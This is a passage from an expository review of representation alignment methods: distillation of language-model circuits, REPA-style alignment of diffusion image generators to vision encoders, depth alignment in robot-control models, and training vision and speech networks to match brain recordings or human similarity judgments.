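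Averages can hide a loss of this kind. Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score that pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component, multiplies their similarity by how closely their importance to the task agrees, and averages the results. On the same kind of name task, GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2 scored 0.918 out of 1, but the paper's figures imply that DistilGPT-2, on average, favored the wrong name.

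### Distillation under the four tests

These language-model students learned from outputs, whereas *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) applied an activation loss to attention heads. Its main task describes which objects are in which boxes and asks what a given box contains. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the student had 1 billion. The researchers paired heads whose removal had similar effects on performance, then trained only the student's paired heads, using the task loss plus 1 − CKA (centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure) for each pair. They used no trained projector between the two networks, so a projector could not account for the match.

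On new prompts, average CKA between paired student and teacher heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on the task alone. Similarity to the teacher's other circuit heads stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so the student had moved towards its specific targets. However, CKA doesn't identify which feature a head carries. If a method uses a trained projector, a low matching loss is a probe score and needs the same controls as any other probe.

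The activation loss alone left the student's accuracy unchanged at 68%. The task loss alone raised it to 73%, and the two together raised it to 77%. Pairing the heads at random reduced accuracy to 58%. Wadhwa and colleagues also intervened on each head to measure its effect on the answer. The rank correlation between the effects of the student's heads and those of their partners rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the task loss alone. The heads' causal roles had become more like the teacher's, though still far from identical. Causal distillation goes further by training directly on the effects of interventions.

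**Correct on new kinds of input.** The new prompts in that experiment had the same form as the old ones. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, ran a harder test with image classifiers. They trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, then distilled it into a student without showing the student any recoloured images. The teacher gave the same answer before and after recolouring 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. Copying the teacher's outputs raised the student's figure to 82.1%, and a method that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's raised it to 79.5%. Both gains were much smaller with a teacher that had no colour training, so the students had learned something specific to the colour-trained teacher.

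Copying a middle layer, as in FitNets, transferred little of this invariance, but more transferred as the researchers moved the match closer to the output. They suggest that the layers after a matched middle layer can still work differently from the teacher's. Copying outputs was more effective than copying middle-layer features for transferring behaviour that the training images never displayed.

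FitNets offered a chance to test whether copied features survive further training, because its second stage trains the whole student without the matching loss. Romero and colleagues judged that stage by its final accuracy, which shows that the first stage gave the student a good starting point. Testing whether the copied features survived would require applying both the original projector and a refitted one to the finished student.

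## What do image generators learn when aligned to a vision encoder?

In feature distillation, the teacher and student usually perform the same task. Researchers who align image generators to a vision encoder use almost the same loss, but their teacher was built to recognise images. A generator needs detail that a recogniser can ignore, so it may benefit from only part of what the teacher encodes.

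### Aligning a generator with REPA

A diffusion transformer generates images by removing noise. In the usual version, an autoencoder first compresses each training image to a smaller grid of numbers, z. Training mixes z with random noise ε to give (1 − t)z + tε, which is clean at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The transformer takes patches of the noisy grid as its tokens and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from image to noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction. Compression discards fine detail that the transformer can't recover, so a newer family of models, surveyed in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng et al., 2026), works on raw pixels.

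Without alignment, image generators learn some features for recognising objects, but slowly. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) compared the hidden states of SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer with 675 million parameters, with those of DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without labels. A linear probe could identify the object in a photograph from either network's hidden states, but it was much more accurate with DINOv2's, even though SiT-XL had trained for 7 million steps.

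Their method, REPA, trains the generator to predict the encoder's features. The frozen encoder receives the clean image and produces a vector yₙ for each patch n. The generator receives the noisy version, and its eighth block (of 28) produces an activation hₙ for the same patch. A projector P, with three layers, maps hₙ into the encoder's space. The loss is

total loss = denoising loss − λ × average over patches of cos(yₙ, P(hₙ))

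where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and λ is typically 0.5. After training, the projector is thrown away.

Yu and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's activations on generated and real images. Lower scores are better. After 400,000 steps, SiT-XL had an FID of 7.9 with alignment and 17.2 without it. The unaligned model needed 7 million steps to reach 8.3, so the paper claims that alignment makes training more than 17.5 times faster. The final scores are closer when both models use guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the requested class. The aligned model then reaches 1.80 and the original 2.06.

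Alignment also made object classes easier to read from the generator's activations, but this did not always come with better images. In the 24-block SiT-L, moving the alignment loss from block 8 to block 16 raised probe accuracy at the aligned block from 68.1% to 71.1% but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves more of the later blocks available for modeling fine detail.

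### The useful part of the target

Yu and colleagues also found that encoders with more informative features about object classes tended to produce better generators, which suggested that the generator was learning what objects are. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 27 encoders in *What Matters for Representation Alignment*. An encoder's classification accuracy predicted the generator's FID poorly, with an absolute correlation of only 0.26. Four measures of spatial structure predicted FID much better, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.89. One of these measures subtracts the average similarity between distant patches from the average similarity between nearby ones.

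A generator can produce better images when aligned to an encoder that classifies images less accurately. PE-Core-G classified 82.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly from its patch features, and a generator aligned to it reached an FID of 32.3 after 100,000 steps. PE-Spatial-B, a much smaller encoder derived from it and tuned for spatial tasks, classified only 53.1% correctly but gave a lower, and therefore better, FID of 21.0. Even aligning to SIFT and HOG, which are hand-designed descriptions of local edges and gradients, improved the generator somewhat.

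Because encoders differ in many ways, Singh and colleagues also altered a single target. DINOv2 produces a summary vector for the whole image, and they added increasing fractions of it to every patch. Classification accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding a shared vector makes unrelated patches look alike. For example, adding (0, 0, 0.5) to both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.2. The experiment therefore changes global information and spatial contrast together. Features that classify better can be worse targets, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that the lost contrast is the reason.

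Their improved method, iREPA, makes two changes. Spatial normalisation subtracts a multiple of the average patch vector from every patch, then rescales each feature by how much it varies across the image. A convolutional projector replaces the original one, so each prediction uses a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of patches instead of a single patch. The table gives the FID of SiT-XL after 100,000 steps.

| Method | DINOv2-B as teacher | PE-Core-G as teacher |
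|---|---|---|
| REPA | 19.06 | 32.35 |
| Convolutional projector only | 18.52 | 24.97 |
| Spatial normalisation only | 17.66 | 21.72 |
| Both (iREPA) | 16.96 | 18.19 |

With both changes, PE-Core-G is almost as good a teacher as DINOv2, so most of its disadvantage came from how it presented spatial information. With DINOv2, the changes mainly speed up training. By 400,000 steps they improve FID only from 7.76 to 7.52.

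*Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) argues that REPA's loss ignores relations between patches because it scores each patch separately, and adds a term for those relations. If every projected patch matched its target perfectly, the relations would match too, so the extra term can only matter while the match is imperfect. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, retrained the competing methods under identical conditions, using SiT-B, a generator with 130 million parameters. The relational term improved FID from 22.39 to 21.64, which is within the 1.5 points they attribute to chance, so it may not matter much.

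Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, separated the two kinds of information directly. They scaled each patch vector to length 1 and called the average over the image, ȳ, the image-level part. Each patch's difference from that average, ỹₙ, is the within-image part. They split the generator's projected activations into h̄ and h̃ₙ in the same way. Because the differences sum to zero over the image, the cross terms cancel, and REPA's average similarity splits exactly in two:

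average similarity = ȳ·h̄ + average over patches of ỹₙ·h̃ₙ

Training SiT-B with each term separately for 50,000 steps improved FID by 9.7 points for the image-level term and 20.1 for the within-image term, averaged over three random seeds. The within-image term alone did better than the full loss, with an FID of 73.9 compared with 77.7, so part of the original target made the generator worse, at least this early in training.

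The image-level part is still useful as an input. When Ji and colleagues gave the generator this part, ȳ, as an extra token, FID improved from about 94 to 67.4 without any alignment. A loss on the activations cannot install information that the network cannot infer from its input, and a noisy image contains little of the image-level information. At the highest noise level, REPA matched the image-level part no better than a prediction from the class label alone could.

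They then combined the token with the image-level loss, which the generator could now satisfy largely by copying the token. A newly fitted linear probe could reconstruct the image-level part with a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the network had almost exactly the activations that the loss was meant to produce. Yet FID improved by only 1.4 points over the token alone.

The token and the full REPA loss worked much better together. SiT-XL trained with both reached an FID of 3.0 after 400,000 steps, compared with 7.9 for REPA alone. When the model generates new pictures, there is no real image to supply the token, so a separate small model has to produce it, and the resulting images are slightly less varied.

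### Do later blocks use the aligned features?

REPA's loss trains only the blocks up to the one it supervises. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026) found that the output of the projector, which REPA discards after training, resembled the encoder's features more closely than any block's activations did.

RECON keeps the projector and, during generation, averages its output into one extra token for the later blocks. During training, that token comes from the real encoder instead. After 400,000 steps, SiT-XL's FID was 3.25 with RECON and 7.83 with REPA. The projector computes its output from the aligned activation, so it adds no information about the image being generated. The later blocks of an ordinary REPA model could in principle have extracted the same information from that activation, but evidently did not make full use of it.

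Keeping the projector explains only a small part of the gain, though. When Razavi and colleagues also used the projector's output during training, FID after 100,000 steps was 17.1, close to REPA's score of about 19. When they trained with the encoder's own features instead, it was 9.2. The later blocks seem to need to learn from accurate features before they can use the projector's approximate ones.

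RECON's later blocks depend on the token. Withholding it during the noisier half of generation raised FID from 3.2 to 6.3. But the token supplies a feature as an extra input, so this result is weaker evidence about whether later blocks depend on features that REPA has put into the block's own activations. Testing that would require intervening on the aligned activation itself.

Alignment may also help by stabilizing training, as hidden targets did for the thin FitNets student. *PixelDiT* (2025), which introduces a generator that works on raw pixels, reports that training became unstable and eventually diverged without the alignment loss. But stability can't fully explain the benefit for SiT. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran fourteen short experiments, each aligning one target at one block. Targets of the same size and overall strength, applied at the same block, gave FIDs up to 19 points apart,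 so the content of the target matters a great deal.

To find out which content helps, Wang, Chen and colleagues took several layers of DINOv2 and isolated what each adds, meaning the part that a linear map can't predict from the layer before. They then measured how much of it a linear probe could recover from an unaligned generator, SiT-B. After 400,000 steps, the generator had learned about 20% of what the third layer adds, but less than 5% of what the ninth and twelfth add. Across fourteen experiments, alignment helped more when the generator was missing a larger share of the added content, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Similarity between generator and encoder before alignment, measured by CKA, had a rank correlation of −0.85 with the benefit. High similarity mostly identified features that the generator was going to learn anyway.

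### Help early in training, conflict later

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* that alignment should stop partway through training. An encoder trained for recognition discards fine texture, because recognising a dog doesn't require the details of its fur. A generator eventually has to learn to produce those details, and by then a loss that pulls its activations towards the encoder's features may interfere.

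The researchers compared the directions in which the two losses push the weights of the aligned block. For images with a little noise left (t = 0.1), where the generator mostly has fine detail left to fill in, the cosine similarity between the two gradients fell from 0.07 after 100,000 steps to 0.01 after 400,000 and −0.49 after 4 million. Values between 300,000 and 600,000 steps are mostly small and sometimes change sign, so the gradients clearly conflict only very late in training. In another test, removing fine detail from the images shown to the encoder left the early training speedup almost unchanged. This supports the idea that the generator gains coarse structure from the encoder, but it doesn't show that the missing detail causes the later conflict.

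Their method, HASTE, also copies the encoder's attention patterns, then drops both alignment losses. In SiT-B, stopping alignment after 100,000 steps improved FID at 400,000 steps from 21.3 to 19.6. In SiT-L, stopping after 250,000 improved it from 8.9 to 7.9. The results for SiT-XL are harder to interpret. Stopping at 250,000 steps gave a worse FID than continued alignment at 400,000 steps (7.3 against 5.5) but a better one at 500,000 (5.3 against 8.1). It would be strange for continued alignment to worsen FID from 5.5 to 8.1 in 100,000 steps, especially as Yu and colleagues used REPA throughout and FID kept improving, from 6.4 after 1 million steps to 5.9 after 4 million. The conflict probably slows progress more than it reverses it.

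Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit from stopping alignment, and also tested whether the aligned features last. They aligned SiT-B to DINOv2's final layer for 250,000 steps, then continued training with the denoising loss alone. Before alignment, the generator was missing 92% of what that layer adds, relative to the best recovery they measured for any layer. The missing share had fallen to 44% after 200,000 steps, but was back up to 64% at 400,000 steps, 150,000 after the alignment loss ended. The generator therefore kept a little under 60% of what it had gained.

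The images improved even as the feature faded. FID at 400,000 steps was 19.32, compared with 20.86 for a model that kept the alignment loss on. This is a good trade for a generator, but it would worry an engineer who wanted to keep the feature, for example to monitor it. The evidence comes from one training run on unchanged data. It also relies on refitted probes, so the part of the feature that survived may be encoded differently than before.

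### Robot-control models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Most such models start from networks trained on flat images, so they may lack information about depth. *Spatial Forcing* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied depth information through a loss much like REPA's. The teacher was VGGT, a network that infers depth and camera positions from ordinary photographs. The student was OpenVLA-OFT, and the loss applied to its image tokens at layer 24 of 32.

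Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 92.7% to 96.9%. Li and colleagues also tried two encoders trained on flat images, SigLIP and DINOv2, and these brought the average to about 94%. The averages hide a useful difference between LIBERO's three suites of shorter tasks and its suite of long ones:

| Alignment target | Shorter tasks (mean of three suites) | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
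| None | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| SigLIP | 94.7% | 91.8% |
| DINOv2 | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| VGGT without position codes | 98.1% | 84.4% |
| VGGT | 97.7% | 94.2% |

On the shorter tasks, only VGGT helped, and it helped at all five layers the researchers tried. This is good evidence that three-dimensional information matters for those tasks. On the long tasks, DINOv2 did about as well as VGGT, and VGGT helped only with added codes for each patch's position. Success on the long tasks also varied between 83% and 94% depending on the layer, with no obvious pattern, so some of the differences may be due to chance. As with image generators, the property a teacher was named for explained only part of its benefit.

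Alignment made depth easier to read. Li and colleagues froze an aligned and an unaligned model and trained a small network to draw depth maps from each one's image tokens. The network produced nothing meaningful from the unaligned model but recovered the layout of the scene from the aligned one. The researchers didn't need depth sensors, and the aligned model runs exactly like the original.

Li and colleagues also tested a second robot model, π₀, in scenes with random clutter, textures, lighting and table heights. This is a harder test of generalisation than those for image generators, which mostly use new samples from the training classes. Alignment raised π₀'s success too, which they attribute to the model locating objects instead of relying on background or lighting. That is plausible, but the improvement could also come from generally better visual features. Disrupting the depth information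 inside the model would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Alignment can also protect features that a model already has. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that training a vision-language model to produce robot actions degraded its visual representations. Aligning those representations during training reduced the damage and improved performance in unfamiliar situations. Preserving features that the pretrained network already encodes should be easier than installing new ones.

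Researchers disagree about where in a robot model to apply the alignment loss. Li and colleagues got their best average at layer 24, deep inside the language model. *VEGA* (2026) aligns the output of the visual encoder, on the grounds that deeper layers have already mixed visual information with language, which makes a match there harder to interpret. But aligning the encoder's output leaves more layers between the feature and the robot's actions, and the alignment loss doesn't train those layers to use the feature.

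## What happens when networks are trained to resemble brains?

Image classifiers often fail on pictures with noise or blur that would barely affect a person. If people handle these pictures well because of how their brains represent images, training a network to reproduce brain activity might help it do the same. Researchers have tried this with recordings from mice, monkeys and humans. Such recordings are hard to use as training targets because they cover a small sample of neurons, the same picture produces a different response each time, and no neuron corresponds to a particular unit in the network.

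### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the need to pair neurons with units. It has three steps:

1. Show both systems the same images, and record each system's response to each image as a list of numbers.
2. Within each system, compute the similarity between the responses to every pair of images. A common choice is cosine similarity, vᵢ·vⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖). The results form a matrix with one row and one column per image.
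3. Correlate the entries of the two matrices, counting each pair of images once.

Suppose three photographs show a cow in a meadow, a sheep in a meadow and a car on a road. One system codes only whether there is an animal, with (1, 0) for yes and (0, 1) for no. Another uses the same code for whether the background is green. Both respond with (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both similarity matrices, the value is 1 for the cow and the sheep and 0 for the other two pairs, so the systems match perfectly.

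A fourth photograph, of a dog on a beach, distinguishes the two detectors. The animal detector groups the dog with the cow and the sheep, while the background detector groups it with the car. The detectors now differ on three of the six pairs, and the correlation between their matrices drops from 1 to 0. A network trained on only the first three photographs could therefore match an animal detector's matrix by detecting grass, just as a collar detector can be mistaken for a dog detector.

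RSA is also unaffected by rotation, because rotating all the activations in the same way doesn't change the similarities between them. This lets researchers compare a brain with a network without fitting a projector, but an RSA loss therefore doesn't determine which units carry a feature.

### How a high score can miss what matters

Several other measures serve the same purpose. CKA, which the distillation studies used, compares similarity matrices after centring the activations. Linear predictivity measures how well weighted sums of a network's activations predict each neuron's response, usually on stimuli not used to fit the weights. Angular Procrustes similarity measures how closely two sets of activations line up after the best possible rotation.

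Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested what a high similarity score guarantees. For each of five sets of brain recordings from monkeys, they started with a table of random numbers and adjusted it by gradient descent to make it more similar to the recordings. As the table changed, they trained classifiers to read task variables from it, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion.

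In one dataset, from an area that helps to control eye movements, tables with CKA scores near the maximum still held less task information than the neurons did. The same was true for linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation, and for some versions that used both. The threshold for a good score also varied between datasets. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to capture most of the task information in one dataset, but another required more than 0.8.

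The explanation lies in how the measures weight variance. Suppose neural activity varies along two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, and the animal's decision depends on the second. Now replace everything along the second direction with random noise of the same size. Cloos and colleagues derive approximations for CKA and for normalised Bures similarity, a related measure that doesn't square the variances:

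CKA ≈ 9² / (9² + 1²) = 0.99

normalised Bures similarity ≈ 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90

Angular Procrustes converts the second figure to an angle, giving a score of 1 − (2/π) × arccos(0.90) = 0.71. CKA has barely changed, even though all the information about the decision is gone. A network trained to maximise CKA would raise its score only slightly by getting the second direction right.

These experiments show which solutions can score well. But a network has to compute its activations from images, so it has less freedom than a table of numbers, and training might not find those solutions.

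Linear predictivity can also hide differences between networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann et al., 2021) compared networks with human inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual area. Fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by 124%, and very different networks then all predicted IT well. The researchers concluded that learning to recognise objects does not readily give features the same relative prominence as in the brain.

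A stricter comparison uses only the part of a representation that matters for a decision. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) found the direction in each system that best separates a pair of categories, such as cars and planes, and measured where each image falls along it. They then correlated these positions between systems, one category at a time, and corrected for noise. Two systems can classify every car correctly and still have a low correlation if different cars lie close to the boundary in each.

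Using recordings from IT and V4, an intermediate visual area, Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between two monkeys. The correlation between a monkey and a network averaged only 0.29 across 43 image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tended to resemble the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and resemblance. The exact values are uncertain because the study used only two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, but the gap is large. Learning to classify images better does not seem to close it, which is a reason to try training on the recordings themselves.

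### A monkey's visual cortex as the target

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, based a training loss on RSA. Their target came from recordings of 392 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, of three anaesthetised monkeys shown 270 photographs for a tenth of a second each. The researchers computed a similarity matrix for each of the ten recording sessions and averaged the matrices.

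The student was CORNet-Z, a small network that learned to sort the CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes. Its loss was

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (Sᵢⱼ − Ŝᵢⱼ)²

where S is the monkeys' matrix and Ŝ is the network's matrix for the same 270 photographs, computed at its first block. The researchers kept adjusting λ so that the second term stayed at a fixed ratio, r, to the first. They applied the similarity term only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data.

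A ratio of 0.1 worked best, raising accuracy from 46.5% to 49.7%, averaged over ten random initialisations. Much larger ratios reduced accuracy. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, the gain was only 0.9 points, from 49.2% to 50.1%. Switching to Adam without any brain data added 2.7 points, so better optimisation could supply most of the same benefit.

To test whether the monkeys' responses to particular photographs mattered, Federer and colleagues built three artificial targets. For the first, they shuffled each neuron's responses among the photographs. For the second, they drew random responses with the same mean and standard deviation as the V1 data. The third was also random but had a much higher mean.

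The shuffled target raised accuracy almost as much as the real one. Random responses with V1's statistics also beat training without a target, though by less than the real data did. The paper shows these accuracies only in a chart, but gives figures for a related measure, the share of a network's errors that at least fall in the right group of classes, such as confusing a mouse with a squirrel:

| Target for the similarity loss | Errors within the right group |
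|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Real V1 responses | 23.9% |
| Shuffled V1 responses | 23.9% |
| Random, with V1's mean and spread | 23.7% |
| Random, with a much higher mean | 22.6% |

A short calculation suggests why one random target helped and the other didn't. For random responses with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity between the responses to two images is about μ² / (μ² + σ²). This is 0.42 with V1's mean of 0.495 and standard deviation of 0.582, but 0.99 with a mean of 5, so training on the target with the higher mean pushed the network towards giving every image almost the same response. The helpful targets may have worked mainly by keeping the responses to different images distinct.

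In line with this, training on V1 increased the variance of the units in the matched layer. But at ratios above 0.1, variance kept rising while accuracy fell, so more variance is not always better. Applying the V1 target to deeper layers instead lowered accuracy below that of the ordinary network, as did training deeper layers on recordings from V4 and IT.

The gain in accuracy lasted for 90 passes after the similarity loss ended. As with FitNets, this doesn't show that the copied pattern also lasted.

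### Training for robustness with mouse and monkey data

Brain data had a larger effect on robustness, which is how well a network performs on distorted pictures. For *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues recorded from about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. The mice saw most of the 5,100 images only once, which made the responses very noisy, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses and built the similarity matrix from its predictions.

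They used this matrix to train a classifier on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. With the heaviest noise added to the test pictures, the classifier was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for one trained without the matrix. Matching the raw recordings did not give the same improvement. The successful target was therefore partly produced by an artificial network, whose own biases may have contributed to the result.

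Li, Brendel and colleagues also tried a shuffled version of the matrix and one computed from VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier. Both helped with noise, but less than the mouse matrix did. They then tested all the classifiers on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled each classifier, so higher numbers are better.

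| Similarity target | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse matrix | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse matrix | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled matrix produced slightly more than half of the improvement by the first measure and half by the second, so only the rest can come from how the mouse brain represents particular images. A classifier trained directly on adversarial images could withstand pixel changes of 0.029, more than eight times as large.

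In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded 458 neurons in V1 of two awake macaques and trained a model to predict the responses. They then trained a version of VGG-19 to classify undistorted pictures and to use one of its middle layers to reproduce the predicted responses. The monkey data improved robustness on 9 of 14 kinds of distortion, while shuffled data gave no benefit. The gains were mainly for noise, blur and digital effects, with none for simulated weather such as fog and snow.

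The two kinds of loss may explain why shuffling had such different effects. A shuffled similarity matrix still specifies how far apart responses should be on average, which can be useful. When a network is trained to predict individual neurons' responses, shuffling removes the connection between the picture and the target. Unless the network memorises the answers, it can do no better than predict each neuron's average response, which doesn't require changing its features. Shuffling therefore removes more of the target in Safarani and colleagues' experiment than in the mouse experiment.

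Li, Brendel and colleagues point out that training a network to predict neural activity also has a drawback. The linear readout that makes the predictions can compensate for many changes in the network's activations, as a projector can in distillation. Accurate predictions therefore only loosely constrain how similar the network's activations are for different inputs.

Two further results from Safarani and colleagues suggest that the content of the target responses matters. Among networks trained with different amounts of monkey data, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after controlling for accuracy on clean pictures. This relationship almost vanished with shuffled data. They also used an artificial teacher whose early layers had been trained on distorted pictures. A student trained to copy responses derived from those layers, using only clean pictures, became almost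 as robust as the teacher in most cases. This kind of loss can therefore transfer robustness to distortions that are absent from the student's training, much as Ojha and colleagues' students acquired some of their teacher's insensitivity to colour.

### What did the networks learn from the recordings?

If part of the benefit depends on the content of the recordings, much of that content may be a preference for coarse detail, as Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*. Any picture can be split into low spatial frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, and high ones, which carry fine texture and edges. Random noise especially affects the high frequencies, so a classifier that relies on the low ones should be harder to disturb.

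The researchers tested this with hybrid pictures that combined the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another. They varied the frequency at which one photograph gave way to the other and found the crossover, where a classifier was equally likely to name either. A lower crossover means the classifier needs less of the coarse photograph to recognise it. On a scale where 1 is the highest frequency the picture can hold, training on mouse data lowered the crossover from 0.53 to 0.37, and training on monkey data lowered it from 0.43 to 0.38.

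Both brain-trained networks also improved most on high-frequency distortions and were slightly less accurate on clean pictures. The mouse similarity matrix mostly reflected coarse structure. When Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues blurred every picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier, the classifier also became more robust to both common distortions and adversarial changes.

The classifier trained on mouse data did learn something from the mouse brain, but much of it may be a general tendency to ignore fine detail, which a blur filter can produce without any brain recordings. This explanation fits the monkey results less well. When the frequencies that matter were measured another way, using adversarial changes, the network trained on monkey data barely differed from the ordinary one, so it may have learned something more specific from monkey V1.

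### Robustness as evidence of brain-like vision

The same problem affects training on higher visual areas. Qian and colleagues cite Dapello and colleagues (2022), who trained networks to match recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The networks became more robust to adversarial images, and their behaviour became more like people's. The change in behaviour is more informative, because networks can become robust without becoming more like brains.

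In the clearest case, adversarial training led networks to a shared solution that was no closer to the monkeys'. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, nine networks trained on adversarial images had an average decision-variable correlation of 0.69 with one another but only 0.27 with the monkeys, slightly below the figure for ordinary classifiers.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) looked for a general relationship between similarity to brains and adversarial robustness across 118 vision models. The average score on benchmarks of similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those for texture and shape. The models differ in many ways besides their resemblance to brains, so the comparison can't rule out that training networks to resemble brains makes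 them more robust. But the weak overall relationship does make robustness a poor measure of whether that training has worked.

Hoak and colleagues also had to exclude seven models with a front end designed to imitate V1. These models alter or hide the gradients that many attacks use, so the attack software could not run on them. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the models' robustness for the same reason.

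In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust classifiers with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants did so about 86% of the time.

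The test's design guarantees that the four classifiers average 50%, because when two classifiers choose opposite labels, a person can agree with only one of them. The test could still have revealed a classifier that people consistently sided with, but it found none. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, well below the 81.3% rate at which people agreed with one another, so robust classifiers share only some of people's categories.

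### Speech models and human brain recordings

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three pretrained speech models (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper) to predict human brain activity. Eight volunteers listened to 6.4 hours of stories while a scanner recorded functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The researchers added a layer that averages a model's output activations and predicts the response at tens of thousands of points in the brain. They then trained this layer and the model together, separately for each volunteer.

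After fine-tuning, two of the three models predicted activity in the brain's higher language regions about 30% better on a story left out of training. The third, Whisper, did not improve significantly, and no model improved in the primary auditory areas. Two controls suggest that the content of the fMRI recordings mattered. Fine-tuning on fMRI data whose blocks had been rearranged in time, or on the activations of a larger speech model, made the predictions worse than those of the original models.

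Better predictions could still come from the sounds of speech, because sounds and meanings occur together in a story. To check this, Moussa and colleagues fitted a linear map from low-level features, such as groups of speech sounds, to each model's activations. They subtracted whatever the map could predict and measured the match with the brain again. In all three models, this removed a smaller percentage of the match in the higher language regions after brain-tuning than before. In the late layers, words with related meanings, such as "divine" and "god", also became closer relative to words that sound alike, such as "divine" and "divide".

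Brain-tuning improved results on every other task the researchers tried except recognising emotion. These tasks used recordings unlike the stories, so the changes carried over to new material. But for most of these tasks, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's layers, so the results don't show whether the model itself uses the information.

The task results are weaker evidence that the models learned meaning. Fine-tuning on the activations of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, improved performance on two of the tasks, the same two that gained most from brain-tuning. Moussa and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the brain data supplied meaning, since text models represent much of it. But one of the two tasks was identifying phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, which is an odd test of understanding. The overlap also suggests that a text model can provide some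 of the benefits of brain-tuning without brain scans.

### Human similarity judgments as a target

Asking people which things seem alike is much cheaper than recording from their brains. The THINGS dataset contains about 4.7 million such judgments, each made by a person who saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) used these choices to adapt the features of pretrained vision networks. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) examined what can be concluded from this kind of fitting.

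The method multiplies a network's final activations by a trainable matrix W and then computes the similarity S between every pair of photographs. The model's odd one out is the photograph that doesn't belong to the most similar pair. For photographs a, b and c, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

where T controls how random the choices are. Training adjusts W to make the human choices as probable as possible, while a penalty keeps it from reshaping the features more than necessary.

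Fitting W made all 20 networks in the study better at predicting people's choices on new photographs. Several came close to the limit set by disagreement among people. No single network was significantly better than all the others, so by this measure, very different networks had become about equally human-like.

Avitan and Golan then tested whether such a comparison can identify the right model when the answer is known. They fitted each network to the human data and used it to generate artificial choices with as much randomness as the real ones. They then refitted all 20 networks to those choices, starting from the networks' original features, and compared their predictions. The network that had generated the choices should have predicted them best every time. It did so less than half the time with 100,000 trials, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. A version of OpenAI's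 CLIP was often the best predictor of choices that another network had generated.

Even broad differences between networks were hard to recover. Lampinen and colleagues had shown that different training objectives give networks different representational biases. Avitan and Golan therefore added ten more networks and sorted all 30 into three groups: those trained with labels, without labels, and to match images with text. The winning network came from the correct group only 73.7% of the time.

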